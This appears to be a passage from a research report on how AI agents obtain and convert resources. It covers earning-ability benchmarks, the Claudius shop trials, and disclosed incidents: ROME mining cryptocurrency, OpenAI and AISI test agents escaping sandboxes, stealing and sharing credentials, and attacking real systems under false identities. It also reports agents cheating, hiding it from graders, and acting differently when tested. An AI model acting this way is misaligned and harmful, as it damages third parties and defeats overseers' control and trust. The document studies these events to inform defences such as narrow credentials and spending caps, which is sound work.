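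The paper also considers what courts could do when an agent causes harm and its creator cannot be found. Full legal personhood could let people shift blame onto software. Qu and colleagues prefer obligations attached to the agent's assets, such as a power to freeze or seize its funds. Anyone who materially enabled the agent's deployment or benefited from it would remain liable.

### How convertible cryptocurrency is

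The argument that cryptocurrency is the most convertible resource rests mostly on how easy it is to hold. Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a wallet at the network level. That helps an agent holding bitcoin or ether much more than one holding USDC, which Circle can freeze. Nearly all x402 payments are in USDC. An agent can avoid the risk of a freeze by holding ether, but ether's price swings widely and few x402 sellers want to be paid in it.

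The case against cryptocurrency is that it can be traced and that holders face checks when they spend it, but how much either matters depends heavily on the amount. A purchase of a few cents attracts little attention and usually requires no identification, and x402 completes it before anyone could intervene. Someone who wants a large cluster of AI chips has to satisfy a cloud company's payment checks and quota, and a wallet holding millions of dollars is valuable enough to justify an investigation. Cryptocurrency is therefore excellent for small purchases of model use and data, but the amount an agent can easily spend is fairly low. It may still be enough for an agent that only needs to keep itself running, if the one-dollar-an-hour figure is realistic.

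The agent could get the coins by mining them at a heavy loss, earning them, stealing them or receiving them from its operator. Tracing is most useful against theft, because the victim has a reason to do it. If an agent spends its operator's coins on something the operator never approved, the payment looks the same on the ledger as an approved one.

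## What agents earn and manage in realistic tests

An agent that could earn its own money would have less use for stolen keys or its operator's coins. In effect, it would convert API credits, which pay for the model's work, into cash. Whether this is profitable depends first on how often the agent's work is good enough to sell, which the Remote Labor Index measures with real freelance projects.

### The Remote Labor Index

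For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few from elsewhere, they had 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives examples including a redesigned engagement ring and a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some much larger jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

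The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The score is the share of projects for which a majority votes yes.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, a score of 2.5%. The professionals had charged $1,720 for those six, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files, childlike drawings and, in one case, a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

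Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, more than twice the previous version's.

| Agent or model | Share of projects passed | Number out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
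| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Better models account for only part of the increase. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the early tests. For the 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It also gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize its drafts. An agent working for itself would have to pay for all of this.

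### From a score to an income

A rough calculation shows whether the work could pay for itself. Suppose an accepted project brings in the average price of $633 and a rejected one brings in nothing. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the expected revenue per attempt is:

0.413 × $633 = $261

If each attempt used $150 of API credits, the limit for Fable 5, each dollar of credits would return $1.74. At Fable 5's own success rate, the expected revenue would be $100, less than the $150 limit.

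Whether Fable 5.2 breaks even depends heavily on which projects it can do. Manus's six successes were worth an average of $287, and at that price Fable 5.2 would get back only 79 cents per dollar spent. But it may do better, because the Center for AI Safety found that newer models did at least as well on projects that took people longer, so their successes may be worth more than Manus's were. The Center also set the limit high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it. Counting only the cost of the work, Fable 5.2 may therefore be able to break even.

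Those prices would probably not last if many agents could do the work. A client who knows that an agent can design an acceptable logo for $20 has little reason to pay $200. As in mining, competition would push revenue toward the costs of the cheapest producer. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect as "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if clients use the cheapest acceptable method for each one, human or AI.

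A larger problem is that the test starts after the agent has the job and ends before anyone pays for the work. It excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose success takes time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. In a real market, the agent would also have to find clients, agree on a price, ask about unclear instructions and handle complaints.

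An agent would also need an account in somebody's name, because it cannot pass an identity check as itself. The freelancers whose work went into the index had verified Upwork accounts and averaged 89 previous jobs and $23,364 in earnings on the platform. Clients comparing bids can see some of that history, which a new account would lack. Selling small services through agent payment systems such as x402 avoids the identity check, but the median seller there takes in only a few dollars a month.

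Rejected work would also do more harm in a real market than in the test, where the only loss is the money spent running the model. A freelancer whose work was unacceptable 59% of the time would soon have terrible reviews. The agent could avoid this by submitting only its good work, but it would have to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges and tuned it on older models' work, where it matched the human pass rate of about 3%. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for the human judges.

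One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why such judging is hard. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. Anyone who opened the model would have noticed the mismatch, and a client who had paid because of the picture would have good reason to demand a refund.

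Evidence from outside the index also suggests that high scores overstate what agents can do unaided. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that an agent could do a whole job (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). Their research group, Epoch AI, later gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

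In a more direct test of earning, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026). Four days is a short time to start a business, and newer models might do better. But a lack of starting money should not have been an obstacle, since the agent could pay for advertising, tools or stock.

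Most of these barriers disappear when the agent works for a person or company that already has clients. That operator supplies the name, reputation and bank account, and receives the money. The agent's labor can therefore be worth a lot to its operator while giving the agent almost nothing it could spend on its own.

### Running a business

Running a shop tests whether an agent can manage money and stock for months. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop that sold mostly snacks and drinks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the agent Claudius.

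In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic says it would not hire Claudius for the job.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Better tools helped, including an inventory list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. A rule that it must research prices and delivery times before making an offer also helped. Previously, it had tended to name a low price and an optimistic date on the spot.

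Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, to stop it from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents had the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it told Claudius that the shop had made $2,649.20 toward a $15,000 target and still needed $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.

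The agents remained easy to mislead. When an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, both agents were ready to accept until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, though this was below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Employees also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than they were worth.

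Anthropic attributes many of these mistakes to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers like friends. This is a serious weakness in an agent that holds its own funds. A shop that sells a tungsten cube too cheaply loses the price of a cube, but someone who talked an agent into sending cryptocurrency could empty its wallet, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

People did much of the work that kept the shops open, including delivering goods, filling the shelves and rescuing the agents from bad deals. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. Andon Labs had a similar arrangement at the seven vending machines it had installed in companies' offices by August 2025. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while staff would help with ordering and restocking for a fee, according to Andon Labs' *Safety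 Report August 2025* (2025).

An AI running a larger shop made larger mistakes. Wiblin describes a San Francisco retail store where Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff restroom, then offered them to customers. Its scheduling errors also closed the store for three days.

Simulations let researchers test newer models without the expense of a real shop. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

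Andon Labs has also tested models in competition. In results from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a simulated busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also began coordinating their prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real businesses that agree on prices risk prosecution, so part of what looks like commercial skill in the simulation could get an operator into legal trouble.

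The $11,182 is simulated money, and nobody in the simulation asks the agent for identification or fails to restock the machine. The result is better evidence that a model can keep a business in order over thousands of decisions than that it could support itself by running one. The real shops used much older models, so neither the simulation nor the shops show how Opus 5 would have handled Anthropic's employees.

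### When the credits run out

Earning is slow, and an agent in the middle of a task may need more of a resource immediately. Wiblin describes such a case from the nonprofit METR's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The task required the agent to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account whose password it had received, but the account had no credits left. Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that only the answers would be scored, not how it produced them. It then searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead.

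Opus 4.6 apparently took only what the owner was giving away, so this was much milder than GLM-5.1's transfer of another team's credits. But it still disobeyed the instructions, and anyone reading only the answers would have thought they came from GPT-3.5. If the work had been real, it could also have sent confidential material to a stranger's server. A spending limit would not have prevented any of this, because the substitute was free.

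Wiblin thinks shortages like this were the main reason a model in mid-2026 might seek resources without permission. Models usually work with limited compute, and their training rewards them for appearing to finish the task. He cites METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very hard programming task. That figure includes any kind of cheating on that one task, and companies report much lower rates on ordinary work. But it fits the results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who found that models took far more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked.

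METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine a program. Anthropic weakened one to find out whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

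The two newer models differ by only two scenarios in 1,000, which is too little to matter. The fall from 39% is large, and it came as the models were becoming much better at paid work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards against misuse. So the model that passed 99 of the 240 freelance projects is also one of the two that rarely reached outside the sandbox. Its greater ability to obtain resources honestly does not seem to have made it more willing to take them improperly.

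A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that companies run many times a day. If every occasion carried an independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one violation in 100 occasions would be 96%:

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Real occasions are not independent, and most will not involve a weakened sandbox with something useful outside it. A model might also break the rule every time in a few kinds of situation and never in the rest. Operators whose work resembles those few situations would then see constant violations, while others would see none.

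These rates may also be misleading if the model can tell it is being tested. As a hypothetical example, if a model recognized half of the scenarios as tests and always behaved well in those, a measured rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 6.2% in the scenarios it took for real. If it recognized nine out of ten, the rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5. Recognizing a test could also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks the scenario is fake may see no harm in using a stranger's password.

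Anthropic has tried to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing that awareness. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic as saying that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior in Opus 4.6. The model had therefore been behaving better because it was aware of being tested, though apparently not by much.

The effect could be larger in Mythos 5.2, whose outputs mentioned suspecting a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Opus 5.5's outputs mentioned such suspicions less often, and it still had almost the same rate of violations, which is some evidence that awareness isn't the main reason for Mythos 5.2's low rate. But these comparisons count only written suspicions, and a model can suspect a test without writing that it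 does.

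## What agents took and used in disclosed incidents

Most of the incidents that companies and testers have disclosed also began as tests, but the accounts and computers the agents reached belonged to real people and businesses. Most details come from the organizations running the agents, which have the fullest records but also have reputations to protect.

### ROME and the training chips

The earliest incident happened during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an Alibaba-affiliated team's agent for programming and other computer work, mined cryptocurrency on chips meant for training it. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

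Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and network traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs recorded ROME starting the steps that produced the traffic.

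ROME had also opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside address, of a kind that can let someone control the server remotely. Its tasks hadn't required the connection or the mining. According to the paper, the mining took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. The paper doesn't quantify either effect or report how many chips ROME used or for how long, which cryptocurrency it mined, or whether it produced any coins.

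The paper also does not identify the wallet's owner. Mining software sends coins to whatever address its user enters, so the address would be good evidence of what happened. A stranger's address might mean that ROME had run malware hidden in code it downloaded. If ROME had created the wallet itself, the key might have disappeared with the sandbox at the end of the task, leaving coins that nobody could spend.

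There is little evidence that the mining was instrumental in Bostrom's sense, although the paper calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The tasks didn't require mining. The paper quotes none of ROME's reasoning and reports no attempt to spend the proceeds. Training can also reinforce a useless habit that happens to appear in successful attempts. The logs support the claim that ROME started mining without instructions, but they don't show that it was trying to acquire money.

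### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release, and it was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service.

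OpenAI explained in an August technical report that agents used a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they worked and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised inside the software service, so agents in other runs could use them too.

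The agents then combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to get in. Inside, they found more powerful credentials. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file from another cybersecurity test.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for answers to copy. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a similar tendency in their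 much tamer office tasks.

OpenAI (2026) reported in a July 28 update to its first public statement that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to access four accounts at four services outside Hugging Face. They used one account to relay internet traffic and prepare attacks, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in.

The technical report gives more detail about the first two accounts. The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. An agent found the login in a public archive of pasted text. From July 9 to July 13, agents used the account to store credentials, attack code and replies from other services.

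The relay was apparently a program that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source who named Modal as one of the four services. But according to the technical report, the program didn't require a login, and an agent took control of it through a flaw. This differs from using an exposed credential, although the report's timeline mentions that agents shared a key for the program. Modal said that the flaw was in the customer's code and that its own infrastructure was not compromised, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

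Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out serious alerts. It still didn't know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on July 19. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the one account the agents had used for storage, which connected the two investigations. The same day, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

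OpenAI had received earlier warnings. After an alert on June 27, staff found agents using the software service as a message board but let the test continue. On July 5, after heavy use by agents crashed the service, staff found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight.

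OpenAI hasn't described the two read-only accounts or estimated what the agents' storage and computing cost the owners. It said in August that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, would publish an independent report on the models' behavior.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered a similar problem on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in all.

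Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created accounts under false identities and used one to praise code it had submitted from another. It also sent malicious files and messages to the project's maintainers. One of them refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent did gain a little computing power, according to extracts from AISI's technical paper published by Willison (2026). It briefly had access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider ran the code to examine it.

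Some of the accounts stayed in use after the agents that created them had finished. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that the agent deliberately published its own GitHub login. A new run normally starts without anything that earlier agents acquired, but a login on a public page remains available until someone removes it or closes the account.

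AISI noticed the activity when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days because nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. iTnews reports that the agent thought GitHub was probably real but apparently decided that the project's developers were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers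 found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations over six runs. The testing company Irregular built the exercises, in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

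In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the company was real but continued. In another exercise, an internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, partly with credentials the company had exposed, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

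The Mythos 5 case is the most informative about converting resources because it includes a failed attempt to get money. The model planned to publish a malicious software package that its fictional target would install. To publish it, the model needed an account at a public software registry, which required an email address. The email services it tried required a phone number, which cost money. It tried to use credentials for online payment companies and searched for cryptocurrency, without success. Eventually it found a way to get an email address for free.

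According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Mythos 5 spent about 260 of the run's 1,881 actions trying to get a phone number, and only a brief part of that effort went to trying to get money. The model also published a software package, which 15 real systems installed before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model then used to access the company's database.

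None of the organizations reported these break-ins to Anthropic. The two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed them, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August and has examined it in much less depth. A wider search of 481 million records, many from work unrelated to cybersecurity, found no others of similar or greater severity.

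### What the agents converted

A single credential led to quite different things, depending on what the agent needed.

| What the agent had | What it obtained | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Hugging Face user credentials | Private data and more powerful credentials | OpenAI test, July 2026 |
| Other exposed Hugging Face user credentials | Hosting for a small program that relayed internet traffic | Unrelated OpenAI research, May 2026 |
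| Leaked login to a storage account | Space for credentials and attack code | OpenAI test, July 2026 |
| Credentials for OpenAI's own cloud | Network services that could open internal systems to internet traffic | OpenAI test, July 2026 |
| Free GitHub accounts | False identities, and logins for later agents | AISI test, July 2026 |
| Credentials from a security company's scanner | Access to the company's database | Anthropic test, 2026 |
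| Credentials for online payment companies | Nothing | Anthropic test, 2026 |
| Chips meant for training | Cryptocurrency mining, with unknown proceeds | ROME's training |

In the 2026 cases, agents used credentials to get access, storage and connections that helped them with a task. None of the disclosures describes an agent selling what it had taken. By using logins directly, the agents avoided most identity checks and the loss of value from resale. Mythos 5 faced an identity check when it tried to open its own account, and it looked for money only to get past that check.

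ROME is the reported case of an agent using computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Known returns from mining suggest that this was a poor use of chips suited to training AI models, but nobody outside the team can calculate the loss without knowing the wallet or the amount mined.

The pattern may partly reflect the kind of work the agents were doing. All the 2026 incidents happened during cybersecurity tests or other technical research, and the tests rewarded agents for breaking into systems. Stolen credentials are an obvious tool for that, while money is rarely useful. An agent told to run a business might convert resources quite differently. Anthropic's wider search partly addresses this concern because it included other kinds of work, but it covers only one company and relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged.

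Some incidents are easier to detect than others, which could also bias the disclosed sample. ROME's mining and AISI's rogue traffic both set off network alarms, but Opus 4.7's break-ins were discovered only when someone reread the logs. An agent that made a few small purchases with an exposed credential would probably attract less attention than any of these.

The agents in the 2026 tests gained access to other people's computers, but the disclosures don't describe any of them using those computers to run a copy of its own model. They still depended on the organizations testing them to run their models, so stopping a test also stopped its agents, but it didn't remove everything they had obtained. OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and Hugging Face had to replace the credentials agents had taken.

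### The dispute over "rogue"

Axios wrote that OpenAI's models "went rogue" during testing, and Quartz called the research model a "rogue agent". "Rogue" can mean that an agent exceeded its authority or that it was pursuing goals of its own, and the evidence for these two claims is very different.

There is plenty of evidence that agents exceeded their authority. OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and found another route after OpenAI closed one. Some also tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from the software that graded them, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

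METR's term "rogue deployment" only partly fits this case, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents and knew the test was running. They didn't know that agents were also running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Critics of the word put more weight on the conditions people had created. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Investigators recovered that many agent actions, but Dubach says the agents' tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring all shaped what the models could do. Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its account of the technical report that AISI also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

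Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published its findings before it knew that OpenAI was involved. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion, which Pinsent Masons also mentions, that the incidents might have been a stunt to show how powerful the new models were, and AISI has no model to advertise.

Anthropic moved away from the critics' position after looking more closely at its own cases. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intended. Claude had been told that everything was a simulation, and its written reasoning repeated this. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behavior was misaligned. It found that the models were reckless and biased toward interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.

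The strongest evidence for the bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during its run, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also reran parts of the record with changes. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88% but hardly changed its actions. The model abandoned its original route only when told outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

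These results are evidence against the view that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, but they don't show that it had a goal of its own. In all four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing anything except its assigned exercise. AISI (2026) likewise attributes its incident partly to alignment failures and says the agent was trying to solve the challenge it had been set. ROME is harder to classify, because its mining served no assigned task and its developers haven't published the reasoning behind it.

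Anthropic tested one of the critics' main points, that clearer instructions might have prevented the behavior. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest text in its context, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since.

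## Controls on what an agent can acquire and use

The reminder about scope worked best on Mythos 5 soon after it was given, so an operator can't rely on instructions alone. Instructions may do more in other settings. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked out-of-scope systems at less than 1% of the baseline rate when they ran with the system prompt and software of its commercial coding agent, Codex, instead of the plainer setup it uses for research. Instructions only affect what an agent tries to do, but operators can also limit what it is able to do. Each kind of limit blocks some conversions between resources and leaves others open.

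### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A narrow credential allows only what the task needs, which limits what anyone can convert it into. A short-lived credential stops working after a few minutes or hours, or when the job ends.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations to replace permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete, and to give an agent a powerful credential only when it needs one. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on the register.

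Many operators instead share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish afterward who did what, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at NIST, the US standards agency. At OpenAI, many research agents shared one credential for the internal service that supplied software packages. That credential let them write files there, so they could build their message board without exploiting a security flaw. In June they also found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's.

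Expiry mainly protects against someone who finds a copy of the credential later. Most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked four years afterward, and an expiry date would have made them useless. Expiry does much less to restrain an agent that is still running, because the agent can request a new credential when the old one expires. An agent can also act many times before its credential expires. The wallet on Base that paid the same address three times a second could make 2,700 payments in 15 minutes. Narrow permissions limit a running agent much more effectively.

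Permissions also have to stay current. Some systems check them only when the agent starts, so a later restriction has no effect until the agent restarts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking permissions on every request. It describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and never reviews that access. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity.

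Narrow credentials require someone to work out in advance what each task needs, although agents are useful partly because they decide for themselves how to do a task. A credential that is too narrow stops legitimate work. In the budget task, a transfer tool that required the finance department's approval would have stopped GLM-5.1 from taking another team's credits, but it would also have left the job unfinished. NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running, and that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

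Detailed US guidance is still in preparation. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from NIST's cybersecurity center, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of public comments and an online resource hub but no finished guide. (The page writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft has "AI".)

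### Secrets that the agent never sees

A broker is a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses, and stores the keys to those services. The agent sends each request to the broker, which adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. The agent can use the service but can't copy the key, so it can't sell the key, post it publicly or leave it for later agents.

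A broker has no effect on credentials that an agent finds or creates elsewhere. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents shared came from a public dataset, and the GitHub login that Mythos 5 published belonged to an account it had opened itself. Hiding the key also doesn't prevent misuse of the requests that the broker allows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of the "confused deputy", a program with many permissions that someone with fewer uses to do what they can't do themselves. For example, an employee who can't delete security logs might ask a maintenance agent to delete them.

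Operators have to adapt each service to work through the broker, and the broker is an obvious target because it holds every key. OpenAI's package service, which gave agents software without internet access, had a role similar to a key broker's. Agents took control of it and reached the internet through it.

### Spending caps and quotas

A spending cap limits how much money or API credit an agent can convert into anything with a price. It works the same way whether a thief, a programming mistake or a misaligned agent causes the spending. Rate limits, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends, restrict how quickly an agent can use a resource and can interrupt tasks that run too long.

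A spending cap on each agent may not limit total spending. If an agent can start ten helpers and each gets its own $20 allowance, the helpers can spend $200 on top of the first agent's budget. The operator therefore needs one cap that covers the agent and all its helpers.

Organizations whose normal use is heavy and irregular, such as METR, find it especially hard to set a spending cap. A cap high enough to never interrupt METR's largest experiments would also have let the thief who stole its key spend a lot.

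Caps also don't stop an agent from acquiring free resources or from getting more from a purchase than the operator expected. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) proposes a broker that checks what an agent has acquired before letting the agent use it.

### Six steps from a request to a usable resource

The scheme separates permission to acquire something from permission to use it. The example of a $20 computer that arrives with administrator rights shows how the six steps work.

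| Step | What the broker does | The $20 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Checks whether the agent may seek this kind of resource, from this provider, for this purpose | The agent may buy one isolated, read-only computer for up to $20 |
| Reserve | Sets aside the money or quota, so that no other request can use it | The broker holds $20 |
| Dispatch | Sends the order with an identifier that prevents a retry from counting as a new order | The provider accepts the order and the payment |
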